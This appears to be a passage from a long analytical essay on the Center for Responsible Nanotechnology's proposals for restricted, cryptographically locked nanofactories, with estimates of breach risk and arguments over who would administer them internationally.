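Nanotechnology weapons tied with superintelligent AI as the most likely cause of extinction on the list. The participants thought nuclear war was slightly more likely than nanotechnology weapons to kill a million people, but only one-fifth as likely to kill everyone. Like CRN, they considered deliberate use of nanotechnology far more dangerous than an accident. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction from any cause was 19 per cent.

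Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to treat the results with caution. They left out blank answers, which would make the medians too high if some people left a blank to mean zero. They also warned that familiar biases probably affected the guesses. The median for extinction by nanotechnology weapons is higher than the one for extinction by all wars, which is not entirely consistent. Some participants may have been thinking of terrorism rather than war, but medians from a loose survey needn't be consistent.

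The respondents had chosen to attend a conference about global catastrophes and were not a cross-section of experts on weapons or chemistry. Treder and Phoenix contributed a talk, *Small Machines, Big Choices*, whose abstract warns of "a fast-moving arms race leading to global war". The survey is therefore good evidence that some people who studied such risks in 2008 took CRN's fear seriously, but it is a poor guide to the size of the risk. This is particularly so because the published figures combine the chance that somebody would build the weapons with the chance that somebody would then use them.

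## The restricted nanofactory: building control into the machine

CRN's answer to these dangers was a nanofactory that would build only approved designs. *Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology*, which Phoenix and Treder published in January 2003 and revised that December, proposed making such machines available everywhere, including in homes. Owners could copy them freely, because every copy would carry the same restrictions. If the restrictions held, people could make cheap goods but not weapons.

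### Separate rules for factories and products

An earlier study of nanotechnology regulation placed the options on a single scale, from giving up the technology to leaving it unrestricted. Light rules let people make weapons, while heavy ones encourage a black market. Phoenix and Treder thought governments could avoid this trade-off by deciding separately what a factory can do and which products people may have.

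Most nanofactory products cannot copy themselves or manufacture anything, so regulators can judge each one by what it does. The organisations that now test cars and medicines could also test those made in nanofactories. Phoenix and Treder wanted special limits on weapons, on devices small enough to spy unnoticed or collect as litter, and on anything that could itself do molecular manufacturing. An unrestricted nanofactory could make all of these, so they proposed the strictest control for the nanofactory itself.

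Parts of this idea were older. *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse*, a chapter from the Foresight Institute's online copy of *Unbounding the Future*, describes Drexler's earlier idea of a "limited assembler", a special-purpose machine that makes only approved products. The Foresight Guidelines, which grew out of a Foresight Institute workshop in California in February 1999, similarly distinguished between manufacturing capability and its products. In the version on Nanotechnology Now, developers should give manufacturing capability only to responsible parties that accept the guidelines, while end products need no such restriction.

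CRN's factory could copy itself, while Drexler's limited assemblers could not. A thief who broke into one of Drexler's assemblers would still have to add that ability. Self-copying would let CRN's factories spread quickly and cheaply, but it also means that anyone who defeated the restrictions could start making unrestricted factories.

### One design's route through the system

Suppose an engineer in Kenya designs a wheelchair that climbs stairs. She assembles it in software from the library of ready-made nanoblocks. When she submits the file, a program measures the size of the wheelchair's smallest block, the energy and power the wheelchair contains, its mechanical soundness and its computing power. This check might be enough for a product made with a simple design kit of the kind Phoenix and Treder thought children could use safely. More powerful products would require a designer with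 an engineering certificate.

While the engineer is developing the wheelchair, only she can make it. The finished wheelchair then goes through a safety assessment much like those for products today. She sets her licence fee, and governments can mark the file to show where factories may make the wheelchair. The central authority then signs the design cryptographically and adds it to a worldwide catalogue.

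The signature is a code that the authority calculates from the file using a secret number, or key. Every nanofactory holds a matching public key, which can check a signature but cannot produce one. If somebody changed a single block in the wheelchair's design, the signature would no longer match the file and the factory would not build it.

A customer in Lisbon now orders the wheelchair. His factory contacts a central controller, which CRN wanted an international body to run, and verifies that the controller is genuine. It then requests permission to build. The controller checks that Portugal allows the design and that the customer has paid. For a medical instrument, it might also require a doctor's request. The factory checks the signature, makes the wheelchair and reports its status to the controller.

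Phoenix and Treder also considered a factory with a fixed library of safe designs. They thought this would be fairly reliable but not very useful, because its owner could never make anything invented later. Somebody might also take the factory apart in private and reprogram the library.

They preferred a connected factory for that reason. In the strictest version, the factory would stay connected at all times and permanently disable itself if it lost the connection. A physical cable would show where the machine was, so local laws could apply to what it made. If engineers found a security flaw in one model, the controller could remotely switch off every factory of that model.

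The scheme has a gap at the prototype stage. Somebody who wants a weapon doesn't need to sell it or list it in a catalogue, and may need to make it only a few times. If an inventor can build prototypes before the full assessment, the main obstacles to making a weapon are the automated check and the engineering certificate. For small devices, Drexler proposed a sealed laboratory with a microscopic workspace inside a wall a centimetre thick. According to the Foresight Institute, that wall would be to such a device what a wall a kilometre thick is to a person. Researchers could build even a deliberately dangerous device there, because only information could leave. The laboratory would suit a machine the size of a bacterium, but it is too small for testing a wheelchair or an armed drone.

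### Invention without new factories

Phoenix and Treder proposed a minimum block size to let people invent things without being able to build a new kind of nanofactory. Designers would work with blocks at least 1,000 atoms on a side, or about a billion atoms in all. Blocks of that minimum size are several times smaller than a bacterium, so a designer could make something almost as intricate as a living thing. But Phoenix and Treder thought the blocks would be too large to handle single molecules or take part in the body's chemistry.

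Block size alone does not guarantee this, because a block of a billion atoms is about as large as a fabricator in Phoenix's factory design, which Freitas and Merkle describe, and so could hold a complete one. To cover this case, Phoenix and Treder also required that no block available to designers contain machinery for mechanochemistry. The restriction depends mostly on that requirement, and therefore on the people who choose which blocks go into the library.

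A designer might also get around the limit by using a large machine. A scanning probe microscope is far bigger than a nanoblock, but its tip can move single atoms. At Phoenix's figure of ten atoms a second, one microscope would take about three years to place the billion atoms of one fabricator. Someone with a nanofactory could make thousands of microscopes and divide the work among them, though assembling the pieces would still be very hard.

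Phoenix and Treder said that any product able to manipulate chemicals or molecules would need careful control even during its design. The approval system would therefore have to determine what a machine could do, which is much harder than measuring its smallest part.

Contributors to a mailing list had argued about this three years earlier. The novelist Charlie Stross (2000), in *Re: NANO: Hacking assembler security*, suggested that each assembler should build police monitoring into any assembler it made. He took the idea from the computer scientist Ken Thompson's trick with a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a computer can run. Thompson's compiler secretly added extra code to every new compiler it produced.

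Eliezer Yudkowsky (2000), in a reply under the same title, objected that a compiler needs only to recognise itself, while an assembler would have to recognise every possible assembler and every dangerous product. He compared this to a compiler that refuses to produce anything usable as a spreadsheet, and he doubted that even limited artificial intelligence could do it. He expected manufacturers to sell machines that build only signed designs, which would not include assemblers or submachine guns.

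Stross agreed that a perfect test was impossible but wanted one that was good enough. He expected only a few specialist teams to design assemblers, so most machines would run similar software, and a monitor could check for suspicious patterns, such as a large number of plutonium atoms in one product.

CRN's scheme resembles Yudkowsky's. The factory only checks a design's signature, so it doesn't have to understand the design. Someone still has to decide which designs to sign, and most of the difficulty shifts to that decision. Today's AI models could examine designs far better than any software from 2000, but a designer could also use them to disguise a weapon.

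### How strong the lock would be

Phoenix and Treder wrote that the control structure could apparently be made "virtually unbreakable" with existing technology. They cited the cryptography in smart cards and digital mobile phones, and expected the film and music industries to use similar methods soon.

The mathematics supports them fairly well. Nobody can forge a well-made modern signature by guessing. Yudkowsky had asked whether quantum computers would make forgery possible, and Hal Finney (2000) replied that some less familiar methods were not vulnerable to the known quantum attacks. In 2024, the American standards agency NIST published signature standards intended to resist quantum computers.

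The rest of the lock is weaker, because attackers can look for faults in the software and hardware that do the checking. The textbook chapter *Advanced Cryptographic Engineering* describes cryptography as a way to build one trustworthy component that a larger design can rely on. In *Unhackable Cryptography?* (2019), the security expert Bruce Schneier criticised a magazine article that had oversold a new cryptographic library. The library's programmers had proved it secure against specific attacks, and Schneier considered it a good project, but not "hacker-proof".

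CRN's own examples were discouraging. In 1998, researchers had shown they could clone the SIM cards in many digital mobile phones. A year later, programmers broke the copy protection on DVDs. Phone owners have repeatedly removed the restrictions on what their phones will run, and 3D printer owners do much the same. *3D Printer Jailbreaking* (Hornick and Rosario, 2015), an article by two lawyers, treated customers who unlock their machines as a common problem for growing printer companies.

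A few locks have lasted longer. Sony's PlayStation 3, a games console that ran only signed software, held out for more than three years. In 2010, hackers discovered that Sony had made a mistake in producing its signatures, which let them calculate the secret key. PC Gamer's *Hackers hack at unhackable new chip for three months. Chip remains unhacked* reports that more than 500 security researchers attacked Morpheus, a chip design from the University of Michigan, and none of them broke it in three months. A restricted nanofactory, though, would have to resist attack for decades.

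Stross thought the signature lock looked uncomfortably like the one on DVDs, but the comparison is a little unfair. A DVD player has to contain a secret key to play the disc, and once somebody extracts that key, other people can use it. A nanofactory needs only the public key to check a signature, so a thief would gain nothing by finding it. The thief would have to alter the machine to skip the check, roughly as people do when they unlock phones, which is harder but would have to succeed only once.

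Stross also asked what would stop a resentful employee from slipping something into a design and signing it with the company's key. Finney's message contains a partial answer, the threshold signature, which several people must cooperate to produce. An authority might require five of seven officials in different countries to take part. This protects against one corrupt official, but it wouldn't help if all seven trusted the same faulty software.

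### One breach among 100 million factories

The restrictions on a nanofactory must be much harder to break than the copy protection on a film. A film company can lose thousands of copies to pirates and remain profitable, but Phoenix and Treder acknowledged that anyone who found a way to build unapproved products could make an unrestricted nanofactory and distribute copies of it.

Suppose there are *N* factories, each with an independent chance *p* of being successfully breached in a given year. The chance that a particular factory is not breached that year is 1 − *p*, and the chance that none of them are is (1 − *p*)^*N*. The chance of at least one breach is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

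If there are 100 million factories and each has a one in 100 million chance of being broken into in a given year, the chance that at least one is broken into that year is about 63 per cent. The world would probably have an unrestricted factory within a year, even though each factory would last 100 million years on average before anyone broke into it. The table gives results for other values.

| Number of factories | Yearly chance of a breach in each | Chance of at least one in a year | Chance of at least one in ten years |
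|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 in 100 million | 1% | 9.5% |
| 100 million | 1 in 100 million | 63% | More than 99.9% |
| 100 million | 1 in 10 billion | 1% | 9.5% |
| 1 billion | 1 in 100 million | More than 99.9% | Practically certain |
| 1 billion | 1 in 10 billion | 9.5% | 63% |

Wide distribution was central to CRN's plan, but the table shows that each time the number of factories rises tenfold, each one has to be about ten times more secure to keep the total risk the same.

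Independence is a poor assumption, because factories of one model would share the same flaws. If there is a 5 per cent chance each year of somebody discovering a flaw common to all of them, the chance of a breach is at least 5 per cent a year, however few factories there are, and at least 64 per cent over twenty years. A shared flaw could also let somebody breach millions of factories at once.

It might be more realistic to count attackers than factories. Most owners would never try to break into their factories, and a skilled group would choose the easiest target. If 1,000 groups make a serious attempt each year and each has one chance in 10,000 of succeeding, the yearly risk of at least one success is 9.5 per cent, whether there are a million factories or a billion. On this view, CRN would do better to reduce the number of capable attackers than the number of factories, and one of its replies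 is about how to do that.

### How CRN hoped to prevent or contain a breach

In his interview with the founders, Jamais Cascio compared controls on nanofactories to copy protection, which he said stops ordinary people from copying a film but does little to stop professional pirates. He expected the controls to have the same result, with the worst uses going underground and harmless ones forbidden. According to Cascio, the founders replied that it was too early to dismiss all top-down regulation as ineffective, and that a combination of central rules and looser methods would be necessary.

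The 2003 paper replies more specifically that a connected factory could report an attempt to open it while the attempt was under way. Phoenix and Treder expected a failed attempt to lead to immediate arrest. This is an advantage over a DVD player or a phone, whose owner can experiment at leisure and throw away the ones that break. An attacker who risked prison each time would get far less practice. A nanofactory could probably also contain many tiny sensors, which would make it harder to open unnoticed than any existing device.

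But the threat of arrest does not deter a government. A state could let its engineers take apart factories in its own laboratories and ignore the alarms, or claim that a fire had destroyed them. This protection is weakest against states, the attackers CRN worried about most.

False alarms would also be a problem. Suppose each factory wrongly reports a break-in only once in a thousand years. With 100 million factories, that makes 100,000 false reports a year, or about 270 a day. If there are 1,000 real attempts in the same year, only about one report in a hundred is genuine. The police would soon stop making immediate arrests, or they would arrest a lot of innocent people.

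Remote disabling would be useful if the authorities learned of a flaw before anybody exploited it. The American satellite broadcaster DirecTV used a similar method in January 2001, when it sent out a signal that disabled a large number of pirated access cards, though pirates later found ways around it. The controller of a nanofactory network would face a harder decision, because switching off one model might leave millions of people without a source of ordinary goods. The authorities might hesitate for days over a flaw that nobody had yet exploited.

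The signal would have no effect on an unrestricted copy, because whoever built it would leave out the receiver. Police would have to find the machine, but they might have some time. A factory running on ten kilowatts in an ordinary house takes more than eight days to copy itself. If each copy went to another house with the same power supply, there would be eight factories after 25 days and about 1,000 after 83 days. A group with industrial power and a one-day copying time could have 128 factories within a week, but by the last day it would need more than five megawatts. These figures give the police more time than CRN's fears suggest. The police's chances would still depend heavily on whether the thieves also kept small "starter" factories, which are easy to hide and need little power.

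CRN's other reply, which extended its argument against a ban, was that people who can get cheap goods legally have little reason to break in. Phoenix and Treder added that a second development project would be easier and more dangerous than the first, so the owners of the first nanofactory should make it widely available before anyone else felt the need to start their own project.

This is their best argument, because most people who unlock their phones want some convenient program and don't want to do harm. If nine-tenths of the 1,000 groups lost interest, the yearly risk would fall from 9.5 per cent to about 1 per cent, provided that the groups that gave up were as capable as those that continued. But they might well be less capable. People who want forbidden weapons would also keep trying even if they could get useful products such as wheelchairs cheaply.

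The plan also undermines this argument in one respect. Phoenix and Treder wanted the lock that kept people from building weapons to also collect payments for commercial designs and enforce local laws. Anyone who objected to a licence fee or a national ban would then have a reason to break it. They would share their methods, as people who unlock phones do, and a terrorist could use them. Fewer people would have a reason to break a lock that enforced only the most important safety rules.

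Even a good lock might only delay the problem. The Foresight Institute's chapter advises readers to assume that someone will eventually escape regulation and make new weapons, and it treats the rules mainly as a way to gain time, perhaps several decades, to develop defences. This standard is easier to meet than "virtually unbreakable", and it fits the calculations better. If the risk of a breach is 1 per cent a year, the chance of getting through twenty years without one is about 82 per cent. Whether that is enough depends on how quickly defences improve, and on whether anyone works on them once the locks make the danger seem remote.

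### What the restrictions would cost

The controller would know where every factory was and what it had made, including medicines, books, sexual products and equipment for political campaigns. Phoenix and Treder suggested that the products could carry tracking devices too. A central authority with all this information would know more about daily life than most governments do now. The Foresight Institute's chapter warned that the people who watch others "often aren't very well watched". Factories would reveal less if they reported only that they were intact and had built something with a valid signature. But the controller would then miss some warning signs, such as one buyer ordering 100,000 small drones.

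A single controller would also be a single point of failure. The need for a continuous connection is the biggest problem, because an earthquake that cut the cables would permanently disable every factory in the region just when people needed shelter and clean water. Phoenix and Treder listed emergency aid among the main benefits of the technology. One damaged factory is easy to replace, since a neighbour's can make a new one in just over a week, but this doesn't help when the whole neighbourhood has lost its connection. Designers could let a factory work for a few days without contact, but a thief could then use a stolen one for just as long.

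An enemy could also exploit the network. In a country that made most of its goods in nanofactories, a false command to disable them would do more damage than many bombing campaigns. Somebody who stole the signing key could approve any weapon for every factory in the world.

Reviewers would sometimes approve dangerous designs even without an attack. Phoenix and Treder accepted that this part of their system depended on human institutions. Suppose designers submit a million designs a year, 1,000 of them are dangerous, and reviewers catch 99.9 per cent of those. One still gets through, and every factory can build it until somebody notices and withdraws it. Phoenix later told the New Haven Independent's *Nanofactories* that more of the danger would come from how people used the products than from the factory itself. If so, even a perfect lock on the factory would leave much of the risk. Reviewers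 may correctly approve a delivery drone and a container of fuel, and a customer may then combine them into the kind of simple weapon Treder feared.

Reviewers could reduce this risk by rejecting anything doubtful, but people would then go without useful products. The founders told Cascio that unnecessary legal restrictions on nanofactories could lead to millions of deaths, much as restrictions on medicines had kept treatments from patients. These deaths would be less visible than those from an approved weapon, so officials would probably refuse too often.

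The restrictions would also burden inventors. Seltzer (2010), a law journal article on digital locks, argues that rules against breaking them hinder open development and improvements by users. Phoenix and Treder hoped to avoid this by giving designers wide freedom within the block system. By 2006 they were less confident. They told Cascio that security agencies and businesses seeking a monopoly would probably both oppose open-source designs, which anybody may copy and change. They thought such opposition would be a mistake, because open development would produce defences as well as weapons.

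In the same interview, they said that governments could easily make unrestricted manufacturing a crime but would find it much harder to prevent. Stopping all private ownership of nanofactories would require worldwide enforcement, which they called "likely impossible, and certainly oppressive". They also thought there would be a substantial danger of disaster if even 1,000 people or groups had unrestricted access, and that the danger might not be much worse with a billion. They meant this as an argument for openness, but it also sets a very high standard for the restricted nanofactory. Restrictions that stopped 99.999 per cent of a billion owners would still leave 10,000 with unrestricted access.

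Whoever approves designs would also decide what people may own. Phoenix raised this issue before CRN existed, asking in the Foresight Institute's *Administering Nanotechnology* whether factories should be allowed to make mind-altering drugs or contraceptives. Such limits would go beyond preventing a war. Under CRN's scheme, a government could ban contraceptives by marking a file, and every factory in the country would stop making them at once. Smugglers and sympathetic pharmacists soften the effect of existing bans, but a restricted nanofactory would leave less room for them.

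Finney had once suggested that a machine should build a design only if 80 per cent of humanity had signed it, which was the most democratic arrangement he could think of. With today's population, even a harmless design would need more than six billion signatures. A participant in the mailing-list discussion objected that voting favours large groups over harmless ones. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo underground in 1995, had tens of thousands of members, while Alcor, a company that freezes the dead in the hope of reviving them, had far fewer. Another participant proposed approving each design unless a majority voted against it. Stross liked this idea but had doubts. It would protect small groups better, but a dangerous design could pass because most people never looked at it.

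## Who would administer nanofactories

Somebody would have to run the restricted nanofactory's central controller, guard the signing key and decide which designs to approve. CRN wanted an international body to do this. CRN also wanted a single international programme to develop the first nanofactory, so that no country or company would already own one when the rules took effect.

### One programme, shared early

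In his article for the Federation of American Scientists, Phoenix wrote that no economic or political unit could safely let a competitor control nanofactory technology. A country with a temporary lead would be tempted to strike. He expected that either the winner would dominate the world through "Draconian measures", including denying others the technology, or there would be a series of increasingly destructive wars. If the major powers owned the first nanofactory jointly, none of them would have to fear that another had it alone.

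CRN thought each additional nanofactory programme added risk, because it was another competitor in an arms race and another place from which somebody could steal the technology. If each programme has a 5 per cent chance a year of losing its secrets, the chance of at least one loss within ten years is 40 per cent with one programme and 92 per cent with five independent programmes.

Phoenix and Treder believed that a second nanofactory project would be easier and more dangerous than the first, which is plausible. Its engineers would know that the machine works and could probably buy better tools. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States did, with help from spies inside the American project. The second project's sponsors might well have started it to get something the first had refused them, and would have little reason to build in the same restrictions.

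Phoenix (2002), in *Ethical Administration of Nanotechnology*, similarly argued that ordinary customers who could not get nanofactories legally would buy unrestricted ones on a black market. One smuggled machine could supply that market with copies, and governments could not regulate or tax what the copies made. Police and companies therefore both had an interest in giving the whole population factories as capable as safety allowed. Phoenix wanted some designs to carry no royalty or tax, because any added charge would encourage people to use illicit machines.

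This argument assumes that smugglers can get hold of a nanofactory. While one programme keeps the only nanofactories in a few guarded buildings, a black market can sell only what thieves or corrupt employees bring out. Distributing 100 million restricted machines would give every smuggler one to work on. Wide sharing therefore makes sense only if secrecy would fail anyway, through theft or because others would soon build their own, both of which CRN expected. If a second project would take decades, a cautious programme would do better to sell the products and keep the factories.

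Governments have tried a similar bargain with nuclear power. From the 1950s, the United States and other suppliers shared reactors and training, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty later promised help with peaceful uses to countries that gave up nuclear weapons. Most of those countries kept that commitment. But India, which never signed the treaty, made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Nanofactories would be harder to share safely because, unlike reactors, they could make copies of themselves.

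In *Molecular Manufacturing: Societal Implications of Advanced Nanotechnology* (2003), Christine Peterson of the Foresight Institute instead recommended an open international research programme with broad cooperation among the democracies, and a parallel project on verifying arms control. A group of democracies could probably agree sooner than the whole world. But China and Russia might see such a group as the kind of competitor that Phoenix thought no country could tolerate, and CRN opposed a monopoly by any single nation or bloc.

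A joint programme might also be slow. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev endorsed international work on fusion power in 1985. The members of the resulting project, ITER, signed their agreement in 2006, and in 2024 its managers moved the start of research operations to 2034. A government that feared a rival's secret project would find it hard to wait that long. It could also join the international programme, learn from it, and run its own secret project.

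### Twenty years to create an administration

CRN made its proposal public in October 2003, after Treder had presented it at a conference in Darmstadt, Germany. CRN believed that no existing body could manage all the benefits and risks. In the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's *CRN Issues Call for Global Administration of Molecular Nanotechnology* (2003), Treder acknowledged that nobody needed the new system yet, but said that creating it at a worldwide level, "where things move slowly", might take as long as twenty years.

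If CRN's founding forecast of nanofactories within a decade had also been right, the machines could have arrived in 2013, ten years before their administrators in 2023. *A Time to Prepare* (Treder, 2005) used CRN's dates of 2015 for "likely" and 2020 for "almost certainly", which were eight and three years before the administrators arrived.

Twenty years is a reasonable guess, judging by other treaties. Governments began negotiating the Law of the Sea Convention in 1973, and it came into force in 1994. The International Atomic Energy Agency was established less than four years after Dwight Eisenhower proposed it in December 1953, but it began with weak inspection powers. The body CRN proposed would have needed much stronger powers, since it was to approve what every nanofactory made.

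The international development programme would make the timing worse. It could not begin until governments had agreed to create it, while a national project could begin at once. To keep its lead, the programme would have to start before the treaty on administration was finished, so its members would have a working nanofactory while still arguing over the rules.

It was also unclear how governments could write those rules in advance. In *Global Geoethical Implementation of Nanofactory Production*, Treder (2006) argued that people should develop the technology soon so that they would know its dangers, but he also wrote that international agreements had to be in place before anyone developed it. CRN planned to address this problem with the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions in several rounds and see a summary of the others' answers between rounds. Treder wanted the experts to define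 the problems themselves and then compare policies across fields, for example by asking how an economic policy would affect the environment. This could help governments prepare for dangers that somebody had imagined, but they could not learn from it how fast a real nanofactory would copy itself.

CRN did not think separate national rules would be enough in the meantime. In February 2003, CRN's *Patchwork regulation of nanotech could be grave danger, warns CRN* quoted Phoenix as saying that a patchwork of extreme solutions would itself be a grave danger. If one country banned nanofactories and its neighbour sold them without restrictions, the ban would mainly send buyers to the neighbour. Still, national rules would give police and regulators some experience, and a later treaty could build on those rules.

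### Three systems of action

CRN did not want a single organisation to handle everything. In *Three Systems of Action*, a version of the Darmstadt paper, Phoenix and Treder argued that security, trade and sharing need different kinds of organisation with different rules. Long extracts of the paper survive in a Finnish blog post, *Kolme systeemiä* (2005).

Two of the systems come from the American writer Jane Jacobs. In *Systems of Survival* (1992), she described a "guardian" morality for people who protect territory and a "commercial" morality for people who trade. *Three Systems Of Ethics For Diverse Applications* (Phoenix 2002) added an "information" system for things that people can copy freely. Phoenix drew on academic science, open-source software and Steven Levy's history of early computer programmers. One programmer Levy described, Peter Samson, wrote software that made a primitive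 computer play music and proudly let the manufacturer give the software to anyone who wanted it.

Phoenix distinguished the systems by how each kind of transaction affects total wealth. Stealing a car gives the thief a car and takes one from the owner, so it creates no wealth. When someone with spare wheat trades with someone with spare eggs, both are better off. Copying can benefit any number of people without taking the original from its author, which Phoenix called an "unlimited-sum" situation. If a design costs *c* to create and each of *n* users gains *b* from a free copy, the net gain is *nb* − *c*, which increases with every user.

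| | Guardian | Commercial | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best suited to | Preventing loss | Mutually useful exchange | Anything people can copy freely |
| Force | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Trade | Forbidden | Essential | Forbidden |
| Openness | Deception permitted for the task | Honesty | Publication of everything |
| Authority | Obedience to a hierarchy | Adaptation to the system | Avoidance of authority |
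| New ideas | Adherence to tradition | Openness to novelty | Constant invention |
| Phoenix's example | A frontier fortress | A neighbourhood shop | An unpaid programmer working at 2 a.m. |

A nanofactory's products fall between the second and third columns, because copying a design file costs almost nothing but making the product takes materials and energy. In 2002 Phoenix estimated that a two-pound nanofactory would need less than a dollar's worth of methanol. By his later energy estimate of 250 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, making it would also take about 230 kilowatt-hours of electricity, or $23 at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. If each copy costs *m*, the total gain falls to *n*(*b* − *m*) − *c*. Anyone who cannot afford *m* doesn't get a copy unless someone else pays.

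Jacobs warned that organisations become "monstrous moral hybrids" when they mix the systems. Her example was a police department that tried to be more efficient by paying officers a bonus for each arrest, which led them to make many false arrests. Phoenix concluded that one organisation could not follow all three sets of rules, even if it divided itself into branches, so nanofactories would need several organisations, each with clear responsibilities.

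Real organisations mix the systems more successfully than this suggests. The American military runs the GPS satellites and gives everyone the signal for free. Phoenix's favourite shared product was the Linux operating system, but paid developers were doing more than 80 per cent of the work on its core by 2015, according to the Linux Foundation. The danger arises specifically when people who can use force, or forbid something, also profit from their decisions.

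CRN's restricted nanofactory uses the same controller to enforce the safety rules and check payments. An administration funded by a share of those payments would have a reason to approve profitable designs quickly. Phoenix had earlier suggested treating the nanofactory network like the internet, as shared infrastructure that governments regulate, companies charge for and volunteers improve. Separate organisations could then check safety and collect payments over the same network.

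### A water filter under three sets of rules

Suppose a chemist in Dhaka designs a filter that removes arsenic and bacteria from well water. Under the information rules, she publishes the file under her name, and strangers improve it. Phoenix thought creators should not have to decide whether or how to restrict their work. For nanofactory designs, the approval requirement limits the risk of open publication, because a restricted factory will not build the filter until somebody approves it. Publishing a dangerous design would do much more harm if unrestricted factories were already in circulation.

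Guardians then test whether the filter can fail without warning and whether fragments could break off into the water. They also have to consider the arsenic that collects in the filter. They accept no money from companies that sell competing filters, and they may keep some of their methods secret to make it harder to disguise a weapon as a filter.

Once the guardians approve the design, a company can add a gauge that shows when to replace the filter and sell the product with installation and a guarantee. Phoenix expected free designs to work well but be less stylish and harder to use, so he thought companies would still find customers. A family that cannot pay the company can make the free version.

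Any one of these groups could do serious harm by itself. Companies would have no obligation to families who could not pay. Volunteers might distribute a faulty water filter to millions of people before anyone noticed. Guardians might delay a working filter with unnecessary testing. The World Health Organization has estimated that contaminated drinking water causes about 505,000 deaths from diarrhoea a year. If the filter could prevent a tenth of them, a year's delay would lead to about 50,000 preventable deaths.

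Phoenix thought the biggest problem might be getting volunteers, who tend to avoid authority, to accept regulation. If the rules frustrated them, they might get or build illicit factories. He pointed out that medical researchers already submit experiments on people to review boards, and he hoped that the training needed to design nanofactory products would teach a similar sense of responsibility.

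Paying for the testing is at least as difficult. A company can pay a laboratory to test its filter and recover the money from sales, but the chemist in Dhaka has nothing to sell. Phoenix expected commercial organisations to fund large parts of the system. But if company fees paid for the tests on free designs, the reviewers would depend on the companies whose products they judged. Governments could pay out of taxes instead, but the countries where free filters would do the most good are also the poorest.

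### The danger of an oppressive administration

An administration strong enough to control nanofactories would be dangerous in the wrong hands. Phoenix thought a nanotechnology police force would need broad powers, because it might have to respond to a dangerous device quickly, forcefully and invasively. He thought it crucial that the force be incorruptible. The guardian rules against trading and mixing with outsiders were meant to help prevent corruption.

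Those rules are much less effective against ambition than against bribery. Police who obey their commanders, exclude outsiders and deceive people for the sake of the task might refuse every bribe and still help their commanders seize power. They would also have cheap surveillance equipment and a record of everything people made.

CRN recognised this danger. In the abstract of their 2008 Oxford talk, Treder and Phoenix wrote that some form of international regulation might be necessary, but they also listed "worldwide oppressive governance" among the catastrophic risks. *Nanotechnology as global catastrophic risk*, their chapter from the same year, has a section called "Destructive global governance". The founders told Cascio that even a planet-wide dictatorship that locked the technology away would not be safe, because someone in power might be "insanely stupid".

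Phoenix hoped that the three kinds of organisation would keep one another in check. He expected an organisation that overreached to make bad decisions until its competitors overtook it. His example was the Soviet Union, which had applied guardian rules to trade and information. But the Soviet Union lasted about seventy years and had powerful rivals outside its borders, while a worldwide administration would have none. Phoenix himself thought nanotechnology would develop too quickly for such slow corrections.

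Companies and volunteers can object to what a police force does, but under the three systems they may not use force to stop it. The guardians' power would therefore need to be divided among separate bodies. One body could approve designs, another could run the network, and national police could make any arrests. Officials in several countries could each hold part of the signing key. This would make it harder for one group to take over, but it would also let each group delay action in an emergency. A government could also use this power to block an inspection and protect its own weapons programme.

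### Whether states would join

States might refuse to create such a body. In *Globalization and Open Source Nano Economy* (2006), an essay for CRN's task force, the futurist Giulio Prisco pointed to the United Nations and the European Union as evidence that nation states do not willingly give up power. He thought existing states would probably have to break up into smaller ones before effective world or regional government was possible. On that view, twenty years was far too optimistic.

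Hughes (2007), in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, also expected political obstacles but proposed a global regime to regulate genetic, molecular and information technologies and spread them fairly. Gubrud had called for a single security system a decade earlier. The best reply to Prisco is that fear can persuade governments to accept limits they would otherwise reject. A country that expects to lose a nanofactory race would gain a great deal from an agreement to prevent the race.

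A country that expects to win the arms race has less reason to sign an agreement. An agreement would be easiest to reach before anyone knew who was ahead, which supports CRN's wish to start early. But at that stage, many governments would not believe nanofactories were possible, and would be unlikely to give up any power over a machine their own scientists dismissed. By the time a demonstration convinced them, one country might have a lead it wanted to keep. An early agreement that required little, such as an exchange of visits between laboratories, would have been easier to get than the administration CRN proposed.

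### Freitas on defence

CRN's announcement, *New nanotechnology analysis* (2006), lists Prisco's essay in the same collection as one by Robert Freitas, the nanotechnology researcher who had described Phoenix's factory in his book with Merkle. In *Molecular Manufacturing: Too Dangerous to Allow?* (2006), Freitas argued that trying to stop all research would make the world more dangerous, because the attempt would fail and would slow responsible groups more than others. Attackers would then have new weapons while everybody else lacked defences.

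Freitas quoted the law professor Glenn Reynolds on a British law of 1875 that barred private experiments with explosives and rockets. Reynolds said that, as a result, German missiles bombarded London and not the other way round. This is weak evidence. The law did obstruct amateur rocket builders, but it left the British government free to develop rockets, which it did in the 1930s. Germany had better missiles mainly because its army spent heavily on them.

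Freitas wanted a legal ban on the most dangerous machines, such as self-copying robots that feed on the natural environment, and lighter rules for safer ones. Governments already regulate fireworks this way, letting anyone buy a highway flare but only specialists get powerful explosives. He also described ways to make self-copying machines safer. Designers could send each machine its instructions from outside, so that it carries no complete plan of itself, or make it depend on a component that it cannot find in nature.

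Some people would break the rules anyway, so Freitas wanted better monitoring and defences ready in advance. He compared them to fire protection, which ranges from kitchen extinguishers to aircraft that fight forest fires. Bill Joy, a computer scientist who wanted to relinquish the technology, objected that a shield against runaway machines seemed so "outlandishly dangerous" that he could not imagine anyone trying to deploy it. By late 2003, however, Joy also wanted to give "the good guys a head start".

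Whether a head start helps depends on how well the defences work. Freitas had studied defences against self-copying machines in the wild and concluded that they should be feasible, but only with significant effort. That conclusion hardly applies to a war between states with nanofactories, which CRN feared more. In 2014 Phoenix thought attacking with nanofactory weapons would be much easier than defending against them. If he was right, developing the technology could increase the danger even if responsible groups did it first. Freitas's case against a total ban would still hold if somebody else was certain to develop the technology, but it wouldn't be a reason to hurry.

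The essay also only partly supports a single international programme. A group with a monopoly could develop defences before anyone needed them, but several groups would probably try more ideas. Freitas wanted his ban on dangerous machines enforced internationally as well as nationally, which would still require some of the worldwide authority that CRN had in mind.

### Prisco and free designs

Prisco was more worried about who would control the designs. He expected companies to license design files that customers would use to make the products at home. He thought luxuries could remain expensive, but basic goods had to be free or affordable: "Coca Cola can be expensive, but water must be free". He hoped many volunteers would create free designs for food, medicines, clothing and other necessities.

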